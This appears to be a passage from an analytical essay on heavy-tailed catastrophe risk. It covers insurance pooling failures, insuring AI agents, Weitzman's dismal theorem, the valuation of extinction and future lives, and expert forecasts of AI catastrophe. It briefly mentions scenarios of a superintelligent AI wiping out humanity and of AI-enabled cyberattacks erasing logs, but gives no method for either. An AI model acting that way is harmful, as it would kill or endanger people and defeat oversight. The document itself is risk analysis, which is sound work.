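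The data also depend on what counts as one event. Historians group decades of separate campaigns under a single name, such as the Mongol invasions, which creates enormous "wars" that may never have been single events. Cirillo and Taleb discuss this and consider splitting long conflicts every 25 years, but admit that any such limit would be arbitrary. Their sources also give widely varying death tolls for single events. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is supposed to have killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that, because the estimate relied on tax records and the rebellion may have reduced the number of tax collectors. The list of epidemics has similar problems. It counts HIV as one event lasting a century, and it includes Covid-19 with only the 133,500 deaths recorded by April 2020, early in that pandemic.

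The plain average is still usually too low for a very heavy tail, but the evidence supports little beyond saying that the true mean is at least somewhat higher, and perhaps several times higher. A finite mean is not reassuring about survival, because the cap here is the death of everyone.

### Why pooling can fail

Insurance normally works by pooling. An insurer can't predict whether one house will burn down, but with 10,000 houses it can predict its yearly bill fairly well. If losses have an infinite mean, however, pooling increases the risk.

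Suppose ten insurers have one policy each, and each fails if it has to pay more than its capital. They agree to share all losses equally. A single loss now has to be ten times as large to exhaust an insurer's capital, which makes it rarer by a factor of 10^α. But any of the ten policies can now produce that loss, which makes it ten times as likely. For large amounts of capital, the chance of failure therefore changes by a factor of about 10^(1−α), so sharing reduces every insurer's chance of failure if α is above 1 and increases it if α is below 1.

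In *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved a more general version of this. For independent power-law losses with the same α of 1 or below, the average of several losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum. Pooling such losses therefore raises an insurer's chance of failure however much capital it holds. Later work, recounted in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025), extended the result to power laws that are not identical.

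The theorem is a limited guide to behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that a risk-averse insurer in the usual economic model would regard both options as infinitely bad and so have no reason to prefer either. They also prove that if the losses have a finite mean, pooling cannot raise the chance of failure at every level of capital, except in the trivial case where all the losses are always equal. A cap makes the mean finite, so the full theorem never applies to real, capped losses. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) also acknowledges that infinite-mean models may not be relevant in practice.

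However, pooling can still be harmful at the levels of capital that insurers actually hold. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) shows that pooling can also fail for capped losses if the range of possible losses is wide enough. The range needed depends on the number of risks and how heavy their tails are. In the table's example, each insurer has capital of 10,000 and one policy, with an α of 0.5 and a smallest loss of 1. The last column discards losses above a million.

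| Insurers in the pool | Chance that each fails, no cap | Chance that each fails, cap of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 10 | 3.2 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 31 percent | below 1 in 100,000 |

A cap restores the benefit of pooling only if the pool is large enough for that cap. A pool of ten is still worse than no pool. Pooling begins to help at 100 members, because the pool's combined capital then covers the largest possible loss, and at 1,000 members it works extremely well. If the cap were a billion, the pool would need 100,000 members to cover the largest loss.

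This can keep insurers from pooling their risks. The first few to join a pool increase their own risk and benefit only after many others have joined, so each may sensibly refuse to start. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden model this in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*. In their model, insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to take part in reinsurance (insurance for insurers), even though the market as a whole has enough capacity to share the risk fully. They suggest that a central agency might help coordinate the insurers.

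### Can insurers cover AI agents?

Trout and colleagues' *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is a blueprint for insuring companies against harm from their AI agents. They believe a single company could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on things such as incident data and safety standards. Their main worry is what they call thickening tails. They argue that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls the worst risks, and that diversification would fail entirely if the tail were heavy enough, because each new policy would add exposure to catastrophe faster than it added premiums.

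Their evidence about frequency is better than their evidence about the tail, and it is fairly encouraging. Between 2023 and 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while their index of AI use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. They warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period, and the indices combine very different kinds of incident. Even a real fall in the rate of incidents wouldn't show that the tail has become lighter.

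For the tail itself, the blueprint relies mainly on the growing severity of individual cases. It also cites Anthropic's Mythos models, which, with their safeguards disabled, have found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This alarming result is evidence of what an attacker could do, not a measured loss. It could mean that the cap on cyber losses has risen, that the exponent has fallen, or that large attacks have become more frequent at the same exponent. An insurer would need to respond differently to each, but the blueprint doesn't distinguish between them.

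The claim that diversification would break down needs more conditions than the blueprint gives. For independent losses, the tail exponent would have to be 1 or below, and the cap would have to be large compared with the combined capital of the pool. An insurer can control the second condition by limiting what it will pay on each policy. If it sells thousands of independent policies with a $10 million limit on each, diversification works however heavy the tail of the underlying harm is.

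Independence is the harder condition to meet, because most AI agents depend on models from the same few providers. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit, and 3,000 of the customers use the same model. One defect that triggered full payment on all 3,000 policies would cost the insurer $30 billion. It would almost certainly go bankrupt, even though no policy paid more than its limit. Taleb and Cirillo make the same point about reinsurance, where many capped contracts on one source of risk can add up to a very large loss.

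The blueprint's answer is for insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. This would make the remaining losses more independent and easier to pool, but it would leave customers without cover for the failure that could hit most of them at once. The exclusion would also be hard to enforce without good logs, because someone has to establish after an accident whether the fault lay in the model or in what the customer built with it.

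For larger disasters, Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for losses below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They put the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers in 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, below this threshold, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost roughly $150 billion, above it. Their proposals for losses above the threshold include an insurer jointly owned by the leading AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government backing. The work on nondiversification traps partly supports this, since a government could bring a pool to a useful size when no single insurer wants to join first. This would not help against a single disaster larger than the whole pool.

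### Where caps come from

Whether a cap offers real protection depends on what enforces it. Taleb and Cirillo list about a dozen examples, including floods, city sizes, loans and reinsurance contracts, whose caps work in quite different ways.

Physics sets some caps. The energy that a fault can release limits the size of an earthquake, and engineers can work out the highest possible level of some floods. These caps are reliable because nobody has to enforce them, but they apply to the physical event, not to the damage. The same earthquake does far more damage once people have built a city above the fault.

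Other caps come from exposure, the amount there is to lose. A thief can't take more records than the database holds, a lender can't lose more than it has lent, and a war can't kill more people than are alive. Such a cap rises as exposure grows, which helps explain why a later breach so far exceeded the 2015 cap on stolen records. For AI, exposure might be the number of firms that use one model, or the number of accounts and machines that an agent can reach. People can lower the cap by splitting a database or giving an agent access to fewer systems, and this reduces the harm itself. With an α of 0.5, cutting the cap to a hundredth cuts the average harm to a tenth, even if the number of accidents stays the same.

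A contractual cap is different because it limits only what one party pays. Suppose losses have an α of 0.5, a minimum of $1,000 and a cap from exposure of $1 billion, which makes the average loss $1 million. An insurer that limits each claim to $1 million pays about 97 percent of claims in full, so nearly every customer will find the policy adequate. But its average payment is only about $61,000, or 6 percent of the average loss. The customers, the people they have harmed or the taxpayer bear the other 94 percent, which comes from the few losses above the limit.

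Limited liability works the same way. Taleb and Cirillo say that a firm's value caps its operational losses. This is true of what the owners can lose, but the firm can cause more harm than that. A small company whose AI agent damages a hospital network may owe far more than the company is worth, and bankruptcy limits what the company pays without repairing the damage.

Insurance contracts can even increase the total harm if insurers withdraw cover after a disaster. An insurer that cancels its policies reduces its own cap to zero, but businesses that can't operate without insurance have to stop work. Insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 2001, and Trout and colleagues write that this froze large construction projects and grounded commercial aviation until governments intervened. They warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United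 States several trillion dollars of economic output over five years, partly because insurers might react in the same way. That figure is a worst case and depends on a chain of assumptions about investors, regulators and insurers.

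## When a loss counts as unbounded

A cap on deaths or dollars lost does not limit how bad people may judge the worst outcome to be. Writers use "unbounded" in three senses, and such a cap rules out only two.

A loss can be unbounded in three senses. In the first, its size has no cap. In the second, the expected loss is infinite. The first doesn't imply the second, because an exponential law has no largest loss but has a finite average, which could be as little as $2,000. A power law with no cap and an α of 1 or below is unbounded in both senses. In the third sense, people treat a physically finite event as infinitely bad. How bad an outcome is need not be proportional to deaths or dollars. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, but someone who thinks that no finite benefit could justify any chance of it treats it as infinitely bad.

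Expected disvalue can be infinite without a heavy tail. One infinitely bad outcome with a probability above zero is enough, even if every other outcome is harmless. If disvalue instead levels off as losses grow, expected disvalue is finite even when the expected loss in dollars is infinite.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument for an infinite expected loss is the dismal theorem, which Weitzman (2009) presented in the climate economics paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The loss is a fall in consumption, roughly what people have to live on after climate damage. Consumption can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the physical loss has a cap. The infinity comes from the value Weitzman puts on the last small amount of consumption.

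Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, with today's set to 1. Weitzman assumes ln C equals μ + sZ, where μ is a known average, Z is a random shock of standard size, and s determines how widely outcomes spread.

His first premise is that nobody knows s exactly, so people have to estimate it from a finite number of observations, n, which he treats as a loose stand-in for scientific studies. Before they see any data, they give each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k), so very large values are unlikely but never excluded.

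If Z followed a bell curve and people knew s, deep falls in consumption would be extremely rare. When s is unknown, averaging over its possible values produces a heavy-tailed curve, whose density at a distance y below the average of ln C falls only as y^(−(n+k)). More data make the density fall faster, but no finite amount makes the tail exponential. Ordinary outcomes reveal little about extreme ones. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares a bell curve and a power law for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 percent chance of more than 3°C and a 15 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. For more than 10°C, the bell curve gives 7 chances in 10 million and the power law gives 1.4 percent.

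The other premise concerns utility, the value that people get from consumption. In the standard function that Weitzman uses, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion and 2 is a plausible value. An extra dollar is then worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption, and a million times as much to people with a thousandth of it. If η is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero. (The theorem itself needs only an η that stays above zero.)

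Under these premises, expected marginal utility, the average worth of one extra unit of future consumption, is infinite. Suppose η is 2 and n + k is 10. Each time consumption falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, an extra unit becomes 7.4 times as valuable. The probability density also falls, but by a smaller factor each time. It falls by a factor of 2.6 between a y of 10 and a y of 11, but only 1.1 between 100 and 101. Below about 0.7 percent of today's consumption, the value rises faster than the density falls, so the average grows without limit as deeper falls are included. Taken literally, this means that people today should give up any amount of consumption for the first extra unit they could guarantee to the future.

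The infinity remains with more data, but its source moves to absurdly low levels of consumption. If n + k is 100, the value starts to grow faster than the density shrinks when consumption falls to about 2 × 10^(−22) of today's level, long after everyone would have died.

### A price on survival

Weitzman therefore adds a floor, D, the level of consumption at which people die. He derives it from a finite value of survival, written V here, which is the extra consumption that people would want per unit of added risk of death. If V is 100, people would accept an extra 1-in-100,000 risk of death in return for 0.1 percent more consumption. The floor is

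D = [1 + (η − 1)V]^(−1/(η−1)),

which simplifies to 1/(1 + V) when η is 2. Studies of how people value their own lives suggest a V of roughly 100, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman presumes that the survival of civilisation is worth much more. A V of 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1 percent.

With a floor, all the expectations are finite but depend on V. When η is 2, people would give up a share qV/(1 + qV) of consumption to remove a chance q of catastrophe.

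| Chance of catastrophe | V = 100 | V = 1,000 | V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33 percent | 83 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 percent | 4.8 percent | 33 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |

The 83 percent is Weitzman's own example. He doubts that anyone can know V to better than a factor of ten, and in the top row a tenfold difference in V can change the share of consumption given up from a third to five-sixths.

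Strictly, the theorem states that for any finite amount of data, expected marginal utility grows without limit as V does, so a high enough V makes the extreme outcomes dominate. If V is fixed, enough data will make them negligible.

### Objections to the premises

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that much of what people know about the climate comes from physics rather than sampling, and that physics might exclude very large values of s. He uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide.

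Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, answers that the loss can be unbounded even if warming is limited. The usual damage formulas leave people with some consumption at any temperature, even one that would boil blood. If consumption would instead fall to zero at a temperature the world might reach, the loss is again infinite.

An exponential prior on s still leaves expected marginal utility infinite if Z follows a bell curve. Millner points out that this prior is another standard way of representing ignorance, and he writes that the prediction would then be thin-tailed rather than a power law. But for a given s, expected marginal utility is proportional to e^(η²s²/2), which grows faster than any exponential prior shrinks, so the average over s is infinite. A finite average requires a firm upper limit on s or a prior that falls as fast as a narrow bell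 curve.

Nordhaus also tests whether the tail is heavy enough. He found that ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 4.2, or 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. He concludes that an infinite result would require a risk aversion one higher than the exponent, which is more than people normally show. However, he derived this condition for the exponent of a density but measured the exponent of a cumulative probability, which is already one higher. The threshold is therefore the measured exponent itself. For the deepest falls that is about 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75, so a risk aversion of 2 is not clearly below it. The data also cover single countries, which could trade with and get help from the rest of the world.

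Nordhaus's objection to the utility function is stronger. Suppose an asteroid might reduce consumption to zero and the world could deflect it for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10^(−10), 10^(−20) or 10^(−1,000,000). Societies don't behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should. The example involves no heavy tail, so the objection applies to any use of infinite disvalue. A finite V gives a more sensible answer. With a V of 1,000 and a chance of 10^(−10), the formula above gives a payment of one ten-millionth of consumption, or about $10 million for a world economy of $100 trillion.

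### Finite utility and Weitzman's reply

Millner agrees that the standard utility function is unsuitable here. He suggests a family of functions, already common in finance, in which the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to (ν + C/η)^(−η), where C is consumption. If ν is above zero, that value is finite even at zero consumption, and so are the expectations. In his example, where η is 4, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 makes an extra unit of future consumption about 10^8 times less valuable on average, and raising it further makes little difference. He therefore thinks a ν above 1 might be a good choice.

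This stability comes from treating destitution as a fairly minor problem. An extra dollar is worth only 2.4 times as much to people with nothing as to people with today's average consumption when ν is 1, but 4 billion times as much when ν is 0.001. Anyone who finds the first ratio too small and the second too large has to pick a ν in between, and the choice within that range matters a great deal.

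Millner also cites a theorem that, if utility is bounded, sufficiently unlikely events never change which policy is better. How unlikely they must be depends on the bound. If extinction is a billion times as bad as the cost of a policy, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction can change which policy is better.

Society's total disvalue can also be extreme even when each person's is finite. In another of Millner's examples, the total is infinite because the population includes people with ever higher risk aversion, in ever smaller proportions. A real population is finite, so its total would be too, but a few extremely risk-averse people could account for most of it.

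In his 2011 reply, Weitzman calls infinity "a side show" and says the main issue is that the answers are not robust. His rough calculation starts from the value Americans place on a life, about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, his heavy-tailed curve would give a chance of about 1 in 20 that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C. If that much warming meant the end of humanity, avoiding the risk would be worth ten years of income to each person. He admits that the estimate has many serious flaws. It would fall if people discounted a disaster centuries away, and rise if humanity is worth more than the sum of its members.

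This more modest version of the argument survives the asteroid example. Nordhaus shows that V can't be infinite, but not what it should be.

Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, dispute even the modest version. They use utility functions that give finite answers with heavy tails, and they set the parameters by having experts examine what each choice implies until the experts agree. The resulting policies change little after "minor and reasonable changes" to the inputs. Testing only minor changes is a weaker test than Weitzman's, because people disagree about V by factors of ten or more. In their model, more uncertainty reduces spending on cutting emissions and increases general investment, whereas Weitzman thinks heavy tails favour faster cuts.

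### When every option carries some risk

Suppose one policy carries a 10 percent chance of extinction and another a one-in-a-billion chance. The second is obviously better, but if extinction is infinitely bad, both have the same infinite expected loss, so the calculation can't favour it. No real policy brings the chance to exactly zero, so this problem arises for any set of options. Weitzman asks how to weigh the tail risks of climate change against those of remedies such as geoengineering, and this method couldn't answer him if both losses were infinite.

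Millner reviews the work of some critics of the dismal theorem, who noticed that an infinite value for the first extra unit of future consumption doesn't imply infinite spending. If people today could set aside 1 percent of their consumption and guarantee that it reached the future, nobody in the future would have less than that amount. With an η of 2, an extra unit would then be worth at most 10,000 times what it is worth today, and the best amount to set aside would be less than all of today's consumption.

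Millner replies that nobody can guarantee such a transfer through a climate catastrophe. In his model, spending can only make extreme warming less likely. Suppose the density of warming T falls as T^(−2), as it does in one simple climate model, and consumption also falls as T^(−2). Expected utility is then infinitely negative for any η above 1.5. If no policy thins that tail, every policy is infinitely bad. The only remaining candidate for the best policy is to spend everything, but that would reduce today's consumption to zero, which the same utility function also counts as infinitely bad.

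One solution is to rank policies only by their chance of the infinitely bad event. This correctly ranks a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance above one with a 10 percent chance. But it also requires people to accept any finite sacrifice to lower the chance by 10^(−20), which is the same problem as in the asteroid case.

Another way to handle an unbounded loss is to ignore any outcome that is the same under every policy. Nordhaus notes that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes would be irrelevant to the choice of policy. This works for disasters nobody can influence, but those aren't the ones people are trying to decide about. When a policy changes the chance of extinction and also costs something, weighing the two requires giving extinction a finite disvalue.

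### Counting future generations

Extinction could be a finite loss and still be far worse than 8 billion deaths. A population of 8 billion with 80-year lives has about 100 million births a year. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at that size, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, 12,500 times the number of people now alive. If a disaster killed 99 percent of people and humanity then fully recovered, the loss would be about 8 billion lives, but killing the last 1 percent as well would add another 100 trillion.

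These totals depend on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If other disasters had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, its expected future would be only 1,000 years, or 100 billion lives. Giving each year 0.1 percent less weight than the one before has much the same effect. With a constant population, the total is infinite only if the expected future is infinitely long and later years get full weight.

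The main argument for counting future people is that someone's date of birth seems irrelevant to how much their welfare matters. Most people already accept this for buried nuclear waste, which might poison someone 200 years from now.

The usual reply is that the victim of the waste will exist and suffer, whereas extinction leaves nobody to miss out. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but not for people who are never born. The view faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. A policy that made everyone alive in 2200 miserable might harm no particular person, because those people would not have existed without it.

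People who do count future lives disagree about how to add them up. Millner notes that Weitzman's model does not explicitly include population size, so it in effect ranks outcomes by average utility. Average utility is undefined when nobody is left, and ranking by it implies that adding a life of suffering is an improvement if everyone else suffers more.

Judging by total utility avoids both problems but leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

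Millner prefers a third rule, critical-level utilitarianism, which values each life at its utility minus a fixed critical level. If average utility is 10 and the critical level is 8, the loss of future lives is a fifth as large as on the total view. But if average utility were 7, an average life would count as making the world worse, even though the person living it was glad to be alive.

None of these rules makes the loss infinite if the number of future people is finite. Giving future people no weight seems hard to defend, but setting the loss at any particular multiple of 8 billion deaths requires guessing how long humanity would last and how well people would live.

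### A finite estimate for AI

Weitzman and Nordhaus mention AI only in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement". In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates what avoiding an AI catastrophe would be worth. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, says Jones has two scenarios in mind. In one, somebody uses AI to make something like a virus that kills everyone. In the other, a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice.

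American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, this comes to $5,000 per person a year. Jones writes that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In his fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified for most of the scenarios and parameters he considers, even when he places no value on future generations. In an earlier draft, Jones estimates that the American response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, cost about 4 percent of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity.

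The rough calculation probably overstates what people would pay. Estimates of the value of a life come mostly from small risks, such as those of dangerous jobs, which people give up a small part of their income to avoid. A 1 percent risk is much larger, and each further dollar is harder to give up than the last. With a V of 100, Weitzman's formula implies that people would give up half of one year's consumption to remove such a risk, whereas simple multiplication implies that they would give up all of it.

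How well the spending works matters at least as much. Spending $1,000 per person a year, a little over 1 percent of American GDP, comes to $20,000 per person over two decades. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending must lower each person's risk of death by at least 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a fifth of a 1 percent risk. There is little evidence about how much any given amount of AI safety research would reduce the risk.

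Jones's rough calculation gives a large figure without assuming an infinite loss, a heavy tail or any weight on future people. The figure is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so putting the risk at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100 would reduce it to $5 per person a year.

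## Very large single events

Jones's estimate concerns an event that kills everyone, but most definitions of a catastrophe set a far lower threshold. The highest threshold used for AI is about 16 million times the lowest, and most thresholds do not account for recovery.

### Where sources draw the line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in the act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) classes harm as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than 1 million people or costs more than $100 billion. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption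 of the global order. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public about catastrophes in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years.

| Source | People harmed | Share of world population | Money | Recovery mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 0.0000006 percent | More than $1 billion | No |
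| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | 0.01 percent | More than $100 billion | For a few kinds of harm |
| Chin | Several million killed | About 0.05 percent | No figure | No |
| Grey and Segerie | About 800 million affected | About 10 percent | No figure | Yes, a catastrophe allows it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 800 million killed in five years | More than 10 percent | No figure | No |

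The thresholds for deaths and money don't match either. Jones uses an American figure of $10 million per life, which makes a million deaths equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues place a million deaths at the same level as a loss of $100 billion, a hundredth of that. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people but would meet the financial threshold, because they cost roughly $150 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that their examples may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million.

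Their scale has five levels and covers ten kinds of harm. For environmental damage, the lower levels run from reversible to irreversible. But the top level for physical harm is more than 1 million deaths "or existential threat to humanity", so a pandemic that killed 2 million people would get the same rating as one that killed everyone.

### Large losses without a heavy tail

An event can be very large because many people depend on one system. Suppose a single AI model sets the doses for two million insulin pumps, and a faulty update would reach all of them overnight. The manufacturer can work out the largest possible loss by counting patients. It has no tail of a distribution to estimate, because the faulty update either goes out or it doesn't. If the manufacturer sent each update to 1,000 pumps first and waited for problems to appear, the largest possible loss would fall from two million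 patients to 1,000.

A heavy-tailed risk can look mild for decades. Suppose AI systems cause 100 incidents a year that cost at least $1 million each, and the costs follow a power law with a tail exponent α of 0.7 and no cap. Only about one incident in 3,200 costs more than $100 billion, so a loss that large occurs on average once every 32 years, and the chance of seeing none in twenty years is 53 percent. Regulators would then have a record of 2,000 incidents with no loss above $100 billion, and might easily conclude that they had already seen the worst.

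### Recoveries in the historical record

Few events in history come near the highest thresholds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about a forecasting contest, says that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20 percent of the world's population, but over a few decades, so perhaps neither killed a tenth of humanity within five years. (Cirillo and Taleb's rescaled figure for the Black Death implies about 35 percent, which shows how rough these numbers are.)

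The Black Death killed something like half of England's population between 1348 and 1350. The crown, the courts and the church all survived, and labourers were eventually better paid than before because fewer of them shared the same land. Income per head therefore recovered much sooner than the population, which took almost three centuries to return to its earlier level. Income per head is a reasonable guide to whether a society still functions, but it does not measure how many people died.

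The most useful reform took about thirty years. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate travellers from infected places before letting them in. Nobody identified the bacterium that causes plague until 1894, but knowing that the disease travelled with people and goods was enough for the officials in Ragusa to make a useful correction.

The Second World War killed perhaps 70 to 85 million people, between 3 and 4 percent of the world's population. By about 1950, most of western Europe was producing more than it had before the war, and Japan was by the mid-1950s. Both had help from the United States, whose factories the war had left intact. Other losses were permanent. The world had about 16.5 million Jews in 1939 and still has fewer today.

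Governments tried to prevent another great war by trial and error. They set up the League of Nations after the First World War, but it failed, and tens of millions of people died in the Second World War. Governments responded by founding the United Nations in 1945, outlawing genocide in 1948 and extending the Geneva Conventions to protect civilians in 1949.

Covid-19 was much smaller. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it led to 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 percent of the world's population. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2021. Reform took longer. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left its rules for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines to later negotiations. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, and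 each answer would call for different precautions.

The Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe is low enough that Covid-19 met it fifteen times over, while the Forecasting Research Institute's is so high that the Second World War did not meet it.

These cases can only give a lower limit for R, the size of loss beyond which a society does not recover. They are also hard to apply to the present. When a medieval village lost half its farmers, the survivors still knew how to farm, but a modern economy relies on specialists who can't easily replace one another. On the other hand, modern societies have vaccines, which medieval doctors lacked.

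### Only survivors keep records

Someone has to survive a disaster to record it, so no historical record can include a disaster that killed everyone. If 1,000 worlds each suffered three global disasters, and each disaster had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, about 343 worlds would survive all three. Historians in those worlds would find that humanity had recovered three times out of three, and they would find the same record if each disaster had only a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A perfect record of global recovery is therefore very weak evidence about the chance of surviving the next disaster.

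This problem is less severe for local disasters than for one that kills everyone, because a local disaster leaves outsiders who can record it. For example, archaeologists know roughly when the Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, although they disagree about why.

### How size affects learning

A society that survives a very large disaster can still learn less from it than from a smaller one, because some disasters destroy the means of measuring them. The An Lushan rebellion may have done this in China. An AI-enabled cyberattack that erased system logs would similarly make its cause hard to find.

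Large disasters also use up the money and staff needed for corrections. Global public debt rose from about 84 percent of world output in 2019 to about 99 percent in 2020, according to the International Monetary Fund, as governments paid for the response to Covid-19. They could borrow because lenders expected economies to recover. Lenders might be less willing to lend to a government facing a second disaster straight after the first.

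People under great pressure may also correct the wrong thing. In February 1349, before the plague had reached Strasbourg, a mob there killed hundreds of Jews, whom people blamed for spreading it by poisoning wells. That June, while the plague was still spreading in England, the king ordered labourers to work for their pre-plague wages. The order did nothing about the disease, and resentment of the laws that followed contributed to the revolt of 1381. Within days of the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered its seven oldest nuclear reactors to shut down, only months after it had extended their working lives. The accident began with a tsunami, which was not the main danger to reactors in Germany.

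Disasters often lead to reforms that years of smaller harms did not. In 1937, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States. A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933, but the year after the deaths Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. British lifeboat rules had not kept up with the size of ships, so the *Titanic* could legally sail in 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people on board. About 1,500 of them died, and within two years maritime nations agreed on a convention that required a place for everyone. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, but only a few at a time, and they rarely lead to reform so quickly.

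These examples can't show how often disasters lead to reform, because people remember them for the reforms that followed. But they suggest that a disaster doesn't have to be very large to lead to reform. Both left governments, records and skilled people unharmed. Another million deaths would probably have added little to the pressure for reform and done far more damage to the ability to carry it out.

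Governments may restrict AI without a disaster on that scale. In the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert also gives a 62 percent chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 and, if one does, a 50 percent chance that it will happen by 2035. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 31 percent by 2035, so experts seem to expect restrictions first. Just after the survey closed in June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count as restricting a first release because the models were already public.

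### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of severity to show how bad they thought the harm would be over five years.

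If organisations and governments take no new AI-specific precautions, the experts see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average estimates are 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fall to 12 percent, but none of the 24 falls below 5 percent. The estimate for competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states, falls more, from about 17 to 7 percent.

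These alarming numbers are not forecasts of very large single events, because the 24 risks include inequality and environmental harm, which build up gradually, and many small losses can together pass a financial threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, its median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses rise steadily between those years, they will total about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030, without any single loss being remarkable. Only part of that would be due to AI, but an expert who added up losses this way could rate fraud as catastrophic without expecting a catastrophe in the sense used here.

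The percentages also can't be combined into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, and because some categories overlap. A biological weapon made with AI, for example, could count under both of the top two risks. The panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, since some participants volunteered and, in the groups with known response rates, only 20 percent took part. As few as 34 experts rated some risks. The top level includes both a million deaths and extinction, so no one can use these figures to estimate how many of the expected catastrophes would allow recovery.

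### Forecasts that separate catastrophe from extinction

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast the risks of catastrophe and extinction separately. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about the near future. They stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

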